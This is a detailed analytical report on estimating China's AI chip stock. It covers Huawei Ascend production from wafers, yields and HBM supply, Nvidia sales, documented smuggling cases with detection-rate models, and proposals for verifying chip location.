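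Export controls stop Chinese factories from buying extreme ultraviolet machines. Huawei relies mainly on SMIC, China's leading foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs), which uses older machines and prints some layers several times. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, conservatively put SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, an earlier article from their firm, SemiAnalysis, gives nearly 50,000 for 2025.

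### From wafers to working chips

Huawei's Ascend 910C contains two logic dies of about 665 square millimeters each. The number that fit on a wafer is approximately

dies per wafer = π × 150² ÷ A − π × 300 ÷ √(2A)

where A is the area of a die in square millimeters. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For the 910C, the result is about 80.

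Many of those dies don't work. The share that do is the yield, which falls exponentially with area because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect:

yield = e^(−defects per square millimeter × A)

Epoch AI calculates that a process yielding 70 percent on a 137-square-millimeter phone chip would yield only 12 percent on an 800-square-millimeter die. For the 910C, the brokerage Mizuho estimated a yield of around 30 percent, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). Packaging ruins some chips too, and Epoch assumes that 80 percent survive it. The full calculation is then

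chips = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield ÷ dies per chip × packaging yield

Suppose SMIC devotes 10,000 wafers a month to the 910C, a little over a fifth of its advanced capacity at the end of 2025. In a year, 120,000 wafers would produce 9.6 million dies, of which 2.88 million would work. They would make 1.44 million pairs, and packaging would leave about 1.15 million finished chips. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

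| Step | Assumption used | Alternatives | 910Cs in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers for the 910C | 10,000 a month | 5,000 or 20,000 | 580,000 or 2.3 million |
| Die yield | 30 percent | 20 or 50 percent | 770,000 or 1.9 million |
| Packaging yield | 80 percent | 70 or 90 percent | 1.0 or 1.3 million |

The alternative yields are plausible. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports that SMIC's yields are below 50 percent, compared with 90 percent at TSMC. If the errors in the three steps are independent, the total could be off by a factor of about 2.3 in either direction. Most of that uncertainty comes from the number of wafers, because SMIC also makes phone chips and AI chips for other companies and doesn't publish how it divides its capacity. Mizuho's 30 percent yield may already include packaging losses, in which case the central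 estimate would be 1.44 million.

The observer also needs to know the chip's design. Huawei's newer Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimeters each, and Epoch thinks Huawei shrank them to improve yield. At the defect rate implied by a 30 percent yield on the 910C, about 48 percent of the smaller dies would work. Each wafer would provide 69 good dies, nearly three times as many as with the old design. An observer who knew how many wafers SMIC had used but assumed they were for the old design would miss two-thirds of the chips.

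Manufacturers can also sell some imperfect dies, because a die with a faulty core is still usable if the design doesn't need every core. The yield formula can therefore undercount usable dies. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found that Huawei had reduced the number of active processing cores between the first Ascend 910 and the 910B, probably because of poor yields or limited capacity at SMIC.

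### When memory sets the limit

Each 910C also needs 128 gigabytes (GB) of HBM, or eight stacks of 16 GB. Huawei can't finish more chips than its memory supply allows, however many logic dies it has. The observer therefore calculates how many chips the logic dies would allow and how many the memory would allow, and takes the lower number.

Most of the memory for the 910C came from abroad. The United States announced controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on December 2, 2024, and required compliance by December 31. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung sent 7 million stacks to China between those dates, and China bought 13 million stacks in total. Those 13 million stacks are enough for 1.6 million 910Cs if packaging ruins none of the chips.

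Epoch estimates how much of this stockpile was left at the start of 2026 by subtracting what Huawei had already used. It assumes that Huawei received 80 percent of the stacks and made about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs from them:

Huawei's stock = 13 million × 16 GB × 0.8 = 166 million GB

memory used = (300,000 × 64 GB + 610,000 × 128 GB) ÷ 0.8 = 122 million GB

chips still possible = (166 − 122) million GB × 0.8 ÷ 128 GB ≈ 280,000

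The second line divides by 0.8 because memory in a chip that fails packaging is lost. The answer is sensitive to the assumptions because it is a small difference between two large numbers. If Huawei had received 70 percent of the stacks, the remainder would be enough for 150,000 chips, and if it had received 90 percent, for 410,000. The memory calculation is better for setting an upper limit on total output over several years than for predicting the next year's output.

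Estimates can also be wrong if they ignore when wafers were started. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will increase its wafers for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026. Multiplying 30,000 by 12 would give 360,000 wafers for 2026. But Epoch allows five months from starting a wafer to finishing a chip, so chips completed in 2026 come from wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026. If CXMT's output grew by the same amount each month during 2026 and was no more than 5,000 a month before then, those months would supply at most about 110,000 wafers.

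### How many Ascends Huawei has made

In the guide to its sales data, Epoch AI chooses its figures for 2024 and 2025 by comparing estimates from SemiAnalysis, the brokerage Bernstein, the U.S. Commerce Department and the press, including the Chinese technology news site 36kr. It doesn't derive them from wafers. This report adds Mizuho's May 2025 forecast for comparison.

| Source | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
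| SemiAnalysis | 450,000 910B, 50,000 910C | 152,000 910B, 653,000 910C |
| Bernstein | 450,000 910B | 350,000 of each |
| 36kr | 400,000 910B | |
| Financial Times | 200,000 910B | |
| Bloomberg | | 300,000 910C |
| Mizuho | | 700,000 of all types |
| Commerce Department | | 200,000 of all types |
| Epoch AI | 400,000 910B, 50,000 910C | 200,000 910B, 600,000 910C |

Some of these figures measure different things. Epoch suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China, which would exclude those with foreign dies or memory. Bloomberg's figure of 300,000 excludes the 910B. Mizuho's figure was a forecast made with more than half the year left.

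Observers can also confuse dies with chips. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend line in 2026. Each 910C contains two dies, so if all the dies went into 910Cs, an observer who read 1.6 million dies as 1.6 million chips would double the count.

The mix of chip models affects total computing power more than the number of chips does. By Epoch's conversion, a 910B is worth about 0.35 H100e and a 910C about 0.77. SemiAnalysis's chip count for 2025 is only 15 percent higher than Bernstein's, but it converts to 42 percent more computing power, about 556,000 H100e compared with 392,000.

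Epoch estimates that Huawei's output in 2025 was worth 530,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval from 450,000 to 620,000. Bernstein's estimate falls below that interval, so the interval mostly reflects Epoch's confidence in SemiAnalysis. Epoch says it prefers SemiAnalysis because the firm's work is far more detailed and it knows the chip industry better. Those reasons are reasonable, but Epoch's estimate is partly based on SemiAnalysis's, so agreement between them shouldn't count as two separate pieces of evidence.

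Epoch's estimates for the two years add up to 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs. By March 2026, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database put cumulative sales at 600,000 910Bs and 907,000 910Cs, or roughly 900,000 H100e. If the earlier estimates are right, Huawei sold about 257,000 910Cs in three months, 60 percent of the 430,000 Epoch expects for the whole year. Huawei may have sold its stock quickly, or Epoch may have raised its estimate for 2025.

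The database counts chips delivered and ready for installation, so its total includes some that weren't yet installed. It also doesn't subtract retired chips, which matters little while most Ascends are only a year or two old. The 113,000 Ascends at Horinger would be 7.5 percent of the 1.5 million sold by March, so an observer would have to look elsewhere for the rest.

For 2026, Epoch estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends, worth 880,000 H100e. It builds this up from the available memory:

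| Chip | Memory | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The total matches a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's plans, but that is weak confirmation because half of the total is itself a planned figure, reported by Tom's Hardware. The amount of smuggled memory is also a guess, which Epoch calls highly speculative. Epoch starts from unusually high monthly revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory and assumes that the excess came from illegal sales at $15 per GB.

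In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that without more foreign HBM, Huawei couldn't make even a million Ascends in 2026. They expected CXMT to supply enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, and considered slower memory unsuitable for leading language models. Their figure for Chinese HBM is close to Epoch's, but they underestimated the total because Huawei designed a chip that doesn't need HBM. The chip is meant for processing the user's input, a stage of running a model in which memory speed matters less. An observer can estimate the supply of a scarce component correctly and still undercount the chips if the rival finds a way to do without it.

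Cambricon, another Chinese AI chip company, is listed in Shanghai and disclosed that it sold 117,436 units of all kinds in 2025. Epoch used the company's revenue figures to remove about 7,200 small chips that don't go into data centers, which left about 110,000 of its main AI chip. Each provides only about 0.26 H100e of compute. Bloomberg reports that Cambricon is aiming for 500,000 units in 2026. GMT8 Press' *At least nine Chinese AI chip companies have shipped over 10,000 units* (2026) counts firms with either shipments or orders above 10,000 units, and Epoch doesn't track most of them. Cambricon's count depends on an annual report, and a host government could exempt a listed company from publishing such details.

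### The dies from TSMC

American export controls bar TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei, but TSMC made a large number of Ascend dies, believing they were for another customer. The best-known buyer was Sophgo, a Chinese firm that Epoch describes as a shell company for Huawei. Through it, Huawei bought about $500 million of 7-nanometer wafers from TSMC in 2024. Reverse engineering then showed the dies matched those in Huawei's Ascend 910B. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo, reported the matter to the authorities and said it had complied with all regulations. In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman wrote that TSMC was under investigation and could face more than $1 billion in fines.

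The discovery showed that SMIC wasn't Huawei's only source. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that TSMC shipped over 2 million dies to Huawei shell companies, and Patel and colleagues put the number above 2.9 million. SemiAnalysis calculated that 2.9 million dies would be enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. At a 30 percent yield, SMIC would need 120,000 wafers to make that many dies, which is the whole year's production in the example above.

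These dies could account for nearly all the Ascends Huawei sold in 2024 and 2025. By SemiAnalysis's figures, the chips from those two years contain about 2 million logic dies, and making them would have taken 2.5 million if packaging ruined a fifth. Patel and colleagues say Huawei's output would have been much lower without the foreign dies. An estimate based on SMIC's factories alone would therefore have been far too low. This may be why the Commerce Department's figure for 2025 is only a quarter of Epoch's.

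The number of dies is still very uncertain. The difference between 2 million and 2.9 million is enough for 450,000 910Cs, or almost 350,000 H100e before packaging losses. TSMC's order records could narrow the range, since the company knows what it shipped to each customer, although it may not know which customers were working for Huawei.

Taking chips apart remains a useful check. A later teardown of the 910C found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. A teardown can show which factory made the dies in the sample, but not how many other chips contain dies from the same source.

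### Legal sales from Nvidia

Imports that the seller reports are easier to count. Nvidia publishes its revenue each quarter, and Epoch divides it among chip models and then by price:

chips sold = revenue × share from that model ÷ average price

Nvidia's own statements can be used to test this method. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that through October 2025 the company had sold 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. Epoch's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million, errors of 8 and 15 percent, which are small compared with those for Huawei.

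The H20, Nvidia's slower chip for the Chinese market, went on sale in February 2024. Analysts estimated that Nvidia shipped about a million that year, and it sold another $4.6 billion worth in the spring quarter of 2025. At $10,000 to $13,000 each, the spring sales were 350,000 to 460,000 chips. An H20 has about 15 percent of an H100's speed on 8-bit numbers, so the roughly 1.4 million sold in the two years are equivalent to about 210,000 H100s.

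In April 2025, the United States began to require a license for the H20, which stopped sales to China. Nvidia reported that it sold none there in the quarter to July but sold about $650 million of them elsewhere, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. In July it announced that it expected to receive licenses to resume sales. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reported in April 2026 that, with imports halted, Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI compute. The ranking is based on the chips' rated speed, and Huawei's less mature software probably wastes more of that speed.

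The United States has since relaxed its rules. In December 2025, President Trump said it would allow sales of the H200, which McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* describes as the most powerful AI chip ever approved for China. A January 2026 rule lets officials grant export licenses case by case. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could permit up to one million chips. The H200 has the same rated speed as the H100, so a million H200s would add more compute than Epoch expects from all of Huawei's 2026 production.

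The rule could allow exports to China of at most a million H100e, but that limit doesn't show how many chips were delivered. In April 2026, Nvidia was still preparing to export the H200. An observer should count these chips only when they appear in Nvidia's revenue or in customs data. Until then, a careful estimate of China's compute should include a range of zero to a million H100e from this source. A host that broke off an agreement would probably lose its licenses but keep the chips already delivered.

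### What it means to trace a chip

In the worldwide count that Koopmanschap and Barten quote, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to a named company, but had identified the facilities housing only 15 percent of the total. To estimate who owns Nvidia's chips, Epoch starts from Nvidia's disclosure that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data center revenue. It then uses analysts' estimates to divide that revenue among Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, and checks the result against what those companies spend on equipment. The ownership data therefore attributes chips to companies by their estimated share of purchases, without serial numbers or addresses for individual chips.

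Epoch attributed 1.12 million of the untraced chips to China. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, this category covers companies based in China and doesn't imply that the government owns the chips. Epoch infers these companies' purchases largely from chip models designed for the Chinese market. The other 3.36 million belong to buyers outside China that are not among the largest cloud companies or leading AI developers, including some that Epoch can't identify. An untraced chip could be running openly in a small company's data center. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish who uses it, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips.

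The 1.12 million figure can't be China's whole stock, because Epoch's own sales estimates include 1.25 million Ascends by the end of 2025 and about 1.4 million H20s. The lower figure may come from an earlier edition of the data or leave out some types of chip. An observer who started a search from it would be missing more than half of the chips.

Through 2025, China's legal supply included about 710,000 H100e from Huawei, 210,000 from H20s and 35,000 from Cambricon, or roughly 955,000 together. Epoch also estimates that smugglers brought in about 660,000 H100e, roughly a third of China's total compute. That implies a total of about 2 million H100e, about 1.3 million of it from legal sources. The remaining 350,000 or so of legal compute would have to come mainly from Nvidia chips sold to China before October 2023, when the US banned the versions then on sale, and from smaller Chinese makers.

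The worldwide total of 20.2 million is also out of date. Epoch expects Nvidia alone to sell 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's chips in the third quarter. The compute sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an October 2026 estimate, based on customs records, that 72 percent of the compute sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China, including China's own chips. Ownership has become more concentrated. Five American companies held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The share that outsiders can assign to a named company has probably risen with it, but mostly because of American purchases, which reveal little about China.

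### As China makes its own memory and machines

In 2025, most Ascends depended on dies from Taiwan and memory from South Korea, so an observer could use foreign companies' records to limit the estimate. But Epoch expects 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, of which 990,000 use memory that Chinese companies could have supplied. Samsung's records don't cover those chips, so the observer has to estimate the output of the Chinese memory maker CXMT instead.

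CXMT's factories are visible in overhead images, but they would look much the same whether they made ordinary memory or HBM. Patel and colleagues expect the company to process 490,000 memory wafers a month in 2030. Epoch cites estimates that the share used for HBM could rise from 9 percent in 2026 to more than 30 percent by then. CXMT would use 44,000 wafers a month for HBM at 9 percent and 147,000 at 30 percent, so the number of AI chips China could make would differ by more than a factor of three.

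Sales of chipmaking equipment can give early warning of new production. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei bought almost none in 2022 but spent $7.3 billion on it in 2024, becoming the world's fourth-largest customer. They also cite reports that the factories they believe Huawei owns could together produce more than SMIC by 2026. Besi's sales are another signal. It makes machines that bond dies directly on top of one another, a technique Huawei plans to use in its Ascend chips from 2030. China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. But EV Group, a private company that makes a related machine Huawei's plan depends on even more, doesn't publish its sales.

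Chinese suppliers are starting to replace these firms. Huawei created its own toolmaker, SiCarrier, to copy foreign machines, and another Chinese company, Naura, unveiled a bonding machine in March 2026. When a Chinese machine replaces a foreign one, observers lose a sale they could have counted. Stockpiles also make the records less useful, because Chinese companies bought years' worth of equipment before controls took effect and can install it later without importing more.

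Lithography is likely to be the last of these dependencies to end. Epoch doesn't expect China to make its own extreme ultraviolet machines until after 2030, so Chinese advanced factories will have to keep using the older type, most of which foreign companies have supplied. Observers can still use export records for those machines to set an upper limit on how many advanced wafers China could print. Once China can build enough lithography machines itself, export records will no longer provide that limit, and observers will have to estimate output from the size of the factories, their electricity use and whatever their employees reveal.

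## Tracing smuggled chips and computing rented abroad

Factory output and sales records account for the chips that a host makes or buys openly. Other chips arrive by diversion, which means moving a controlled chip from its declared buyer or location to a forbidden one. Most of these chips leave the manufacturer legally. A company in Malaysia or Singapore orders servers, signs papers that name it as the user, and sends the servers on to China. Until November 2026, American suppliers didn't need a license to ship AI chips to either country, so the first shipment looked legal.

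### How diversion comes to light

Investigators look for buyers who have bought more chips than they have installed. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out AI chips, started in 2023. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more, according to reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). When Nvidia cataloged the servers at the company's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000 chips.

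An observer who couldn't enter the sites could make a rougher version of the same comparison from the buildings' cooling capacity. At 1.45 kW for each H100, 136,000 chips need about 197 MW of IT power, and 86,000 need about 125 MW. Megaspeed's newer chips would raise both figures. Buildings with enough cooling for only the smaller number would suggest that many chips were elsewhere. But the two figures differ by a factor of 1.6, and the cooling model can be wrong by a factor of 1.4, so only a very large shortfall would stand out. Even then, the missing chips might be in a warehouse or at a site nobody inspected. Epoch's calculations are consistent with none of Megaspeed's chips having reached China.

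A buyer's history can raise suspicion before anyone inspects its servers. *Cotton to Lutnick* (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2025) describes Megaspeed as a spin-off of 7Road, a cloud company owned by the Chinese government, and asks the Commerce Department to investigate how it received billions of dollars' worth of American chips. A two-year-old company with orders that large deserves a check, though many honest AI cloud companies are just as young.

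Dealers in China openly advertise smuggled chips because selling them isn't illegal there. Epoch cites a Wall Street Journal investigation that counted more than 70 distributors in 2024 and a New York Times one that found nearly 100 stores. The Financial Times reported sales of over $1 billion in three months of 2025. The advertisements show that chips are getting through but not how many, since several dealers may be offering the same chips and a company that arranges its own smuggling doesn't need to advertise.

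Repair counts could provide another estimate of the stock. If, hypothetically, 5 percent of chips failed each year and repair shops fixed 5,000, about 100,000 would be in use. The estimate depends heavily on the failure rate. Nvidia would see few of these repairs, since it doesn't support or repair restricted products, according to a spokesman's statement to The Verge reproduced by Techyes. The observer would need figures from independent repairers in China.

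Seizures are firm evidence of attempted smuggling, but the amounts seized are small. In Operation Gatekeeper, American authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. That is 2 percent of the sum in the largest smuggling case. Any estimate of what the host has must also exclude seized chips and chips from failed plots. In one case, prosecutors accused three people of trying to send servers to China through a Thai company. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* quotes Nvidia's claim that the would-be smugglers never received any chips from Nvidia.

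### Three investigations

The Justice and Commerce Departments said in November 2026 that they had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations. The two largest prosecutions that year and the Megaspeed investigation show what kind of evidence emerges and how late it emerges.

| Case | What moved | Value | Main evidence made public | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers | About 80,000 chips, by Epoch's estimate | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million allegedly sent to China in a few weeks | Fake servers at inspections, camera recordings, messages | Began around October 2023, charges in March 2026 |
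| Earthmade | Servers with Nvidia A100 and H100 chips | Over $300 million | Emails, shipping papers, bank records | 2023 to 2024, arrest in October 2026 |
| Megaspeed | About 50,000 chips unaccounted for | About $1.7 billion | Suspicious activity flagged by the Commerce Department, inventory of servers | Imports from 2023, investigation from 2024 |

The first case involves servers built by Super Micro, an American manufacturer. Prosecutors allege that a co-founder of the company, a manager in its Taiwan office and a broker, Ting-Wei Sun, arranged for a firm in Southeast Asia to order the servers in its own name. The firm received them by way of Taiwan, repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the group prepared for an audit by the manufacturer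 in August 2025 by filling a rented warehouse with thousands of nonworking dummy servers. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker peeling off serial number labels with a hair dryer and sticking them on the dummies before a Commerce Department inspection. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). The co-founder has pleaded not guilty.

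Inspectors can detect this trick by asking for the servers to be switched on, but not by reading labels alone. Another warning sign was that the buyer, according to prosecutors quoted by Epoch, had no capacity to store or use the quantities it was ordering. At 1.45 kW per chip, 80,000 chips would need a data center with about 116 MW of IT power, which is large enough to identify from above.

Earthmade Computer, a California company, allegedly sold servers to buyers in China while telling manufacturers that the customers were in Malaysia and Singapore. One order, in January 2024, was for 27 servers with H100 chips, for about $7.6 million. According to IANS's *US man charged in $300 million China tech case*, the servers went from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur, and in March 2024 an alleged conspirator emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone on to a buyer in China. Earthmade also received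 more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies that year. Shipping companies normally receive money for moving goods, so large payments from them are a clue to smuggling.

At $281,000 a server, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers, or 8,500 H100s if each held the usual eight. This figure is rough because the alleged scheme also involved older, cheaper A100s. The arrest came two and a half years after the email, though investigators may have known about the scheme long before they made it public.

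In the Megaspeed case, the Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed in June, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month. Only in November 2026 did the department add Megaspeed and six affiliates to its Entity List, which restricts exports to the firms named on it, according to Stanciuc's *US blacklists Megaspeed* (2026). US authorities had announced no criminal charges against Megaspeed when they published their account of the case that month.

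These delays make it harder for an observer to know what the host has now. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Extended Prison Time Possible for Illegal Exports to China* describes an earlier case in which prosecutors alleged that two Chinese nationals had exported chips from October 2022 to July 2025. Chips that arrive early in such a scheme could complete several training runs before anyone counts them. The evidence comes mostly from outside China, in the records of manufacturers, shippers, banks and third-country officials, so the host can't cut it off by ending its cooperation.

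### Estimating the chips nobody caught

In 2023, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, expected smugglers to bring only hundreds of controlled AI chips into China that year, or plausibly a few thousand. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) reports a much higher estimate for 2024 from a paper by Grunewald and Fist, which put the number between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. The second estimate is higher partly because the United States tightened its controls in October 2023, which increased smuggling, and partly because the evidence improved.

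Epoch estimated the total through 2025 in two ways, from the cases of diversion and from the resale market. The first calculation is approximately

smuggled chips = chips in known cases × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

The known cases amount to about 282,000 H100e, most of it from Super Micro (141,000) and Megaspeed (111,000). If three-quarters of the Super Micro compute, half of the Megaspeed compute, and all of the compute in the smaller cases reached China, the total would be about 191,000 H100e. Epoch also cuts the total by about a fifth because some reports will be wrong, which brings it to 153,000. If investigators detected a quarter of all smuggling, the true total would be about 610,000. At a detection rate of 10 percent it would be 1.5 million, and at 80 percent 190,000. Epoch's full simulation gives similar figures, with a median of 530,000 and a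 90 percent interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The detection rate therefore accounts for most of the uncertainty, and nobody has measured it. Epoch based its median of 25 percent partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Chip smugglers might be easier to catch, because the goods come from a few manufacturers that keep records. They might also be harder to catch, because they combine several methods. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* concludes for that reason that evasion is probably more common than people suspect. The Earthmade case is slight evidence of this, since its shipments ended in 2024 but it was missing from the list Epoch published in April 2026.

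The resale calculation follows the method of Grunewald and Fist:

smuggled chips = number of dealers × chips per dealer ÷ share of chips sold through dealers

For 2024, Epoch used ranges of 38 to 150 dealers and 204 to 12,000 chips per dealer. The midpoints on a logarithmic scale are about 75 dealers and 1,560 chips per dealer, which gives 117,000 chips. If 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through dealers, the total is about 143,000. This estimate can't be precise, because the high figure for chips per dealer is nearly 60 times the low one.

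| Estimate | Period | Chips (90 percent interval) | H100e (90 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 378,000 (191,000 to 1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

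The estimates agree fairly well but are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch's resale model borrows its method and some of its numbers. Epoch's figures in H100e are higher mainly because it assumes more of the chips are recent models.

Epoch's interval may also be too narrow. Epoch averages the results of two methods, and the combined interval starts at 290,000, above the lower limit of either method alone (180,000 and 230,000). Averaging reduces uncertainty only to the extent that the methods' errors are independent. Both rely heavily on journalists' findings, and some of the same chips appear in both.

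Given these cases, American officials' estimate that about 25,000 restricted chips had reached China, reported in mid-2025, looks much too low. Prosecutors say the group sent $510 million worth of Super Micro servers to China between late April and mid-May 2025. At Epoch's ratio, those servers would contain about 16,000 chips.

Smuggling adds more uncertainty to China's total than any other source. Adding Epoch's interval for smuggled compute to the about 1.3 million H100e from legal sources through 2025 would give a total of about 1.6 million to 2.9 million.

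### Asking a chip where it is

A manufacturer could find many diverted chips if they reported their own location. A known server sends a message to the chip and measures how long the reply takes. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits the distance:

greatest possible distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2

Light travels about 200,000 kilometers a second in optical fiber. If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 500 kilometers away, since the signal has to travel there and back. The nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is about 1,900 kilometers from Kuala Lumpur, so a reply from there would take at least 19 milliseconds. An operator can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so a fast reply proves that the chip is nearby. A busy network can also delay replies, so a slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away.

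The chip has to sign its reply with a secret key stored in the hardware. Otherwise an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur could reply in place of a chip in China.

CSET, the Georgetown research center, estimates that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal takes about a third of a millisecond to travel that distance and back, and every unexplained millisecond of delay adds 100 kilometers of uncertainty. The method can distinguish Malaysia from China, but it can't show whether a chip is in the declared building or in a warehouse across town.

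Nvidia has software for tracking chips, called Fleet Intelligence. An open-source program on each server collects data and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). On the two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the software also uses cryptography to confirm that the hardware is genuine. It works on the older Hopper chips too, but without that confirmation. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software estimates location from the server data and communication delays.

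On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the software at non-U.S. neoclouds, which are companies that mainly rent out AI chips. It also plans physical checks after delivery. It gave no start date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no penalties for customers who refuse. The software covers a little over 100,000 chips, compared with the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips that Nvidia had sold outside China by October 2025.

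Congress may make such checks compulsory through the Chip Security Act, which would make the Commerce Department require a location or inventory check on advanced chips sent abroad. In early December 2026, the last of the lawmakers whose consent was needed agreed to include the act in the annual defense bill, which still had to pass (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, had called tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the act, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia's announcement two weeks later supports him.

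*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. That version would allow periodic audits at the buyer's site as an alternative to signals from the chip, and would give the department up to a year to impose a requirement. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that inspections should be random, because a buyer who knows the date can prepare. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case make this a strong objection.

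Location checks work only if the manufacturer is outside the host's control. Nvidia issues the keys, keeps the list of chips and is subject to American law. Huawei would do the same for its Ascend chips under Chinese law, and Beijing could order it to confirm a false location or refuse to confirm one. The checks therefore don't help an observer count the 1.5 million Ascends sold by March 2026, and they will cover a shrinking share of China's compute if domestic production grows as expected.

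A smuggled chip can also evade tracking by staying offline. Training doesn't require an internet connection once the data is on site, so an operator can disconnect the cluster or block the tracking messages. Fleet Intelligence only reads data, and its published design includes no way to disable a chip that stops sending it.

Chips that stop reporting still provide evidence, because the manufacturer would know which ones had stopped, where they last were and who bought them. Suppose a million chips abroad reported regularly, and at any time 1 percent, or 10,000, were not reporting because of faults, repairs or network problems. Five thousand smuggled chips would go unnoticed among these if they came from many buyers, but they would be obvious if one customer's chips all stopped reporting in the same month. The observer would learn that the chips had probably gone, but not where they went.

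### Computing rented in third countries

A Chinese company can also rent advanced chips in another country's data center instead of importing them. Until late 2026 American rules generally allowed this, so Epoch excludes rented computing from its smuggling estimates. In a letter described in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on Nvidia chips overseas.

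Rented chips are missing from the observer's balance altogether. They are not part of the host's production or imports, and they are not at any site in its territory. The compute available to the host is therefore

available compute = chips in the host's territory + chips its firms rent abroad

Satellites can help measure a foreign data center but can't identify its tenant. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'* summarizes a New York Times report that A201, a data center due to open in Malaysia in 2027 with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers, is expected to supply a Chinese technology company. A satellite image would look the same if the customer were a Malaysian bank. Chip ownership may not reveal the user either. A CBS News investigation found that Chinese-owned firms based in the United States had leased or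 sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

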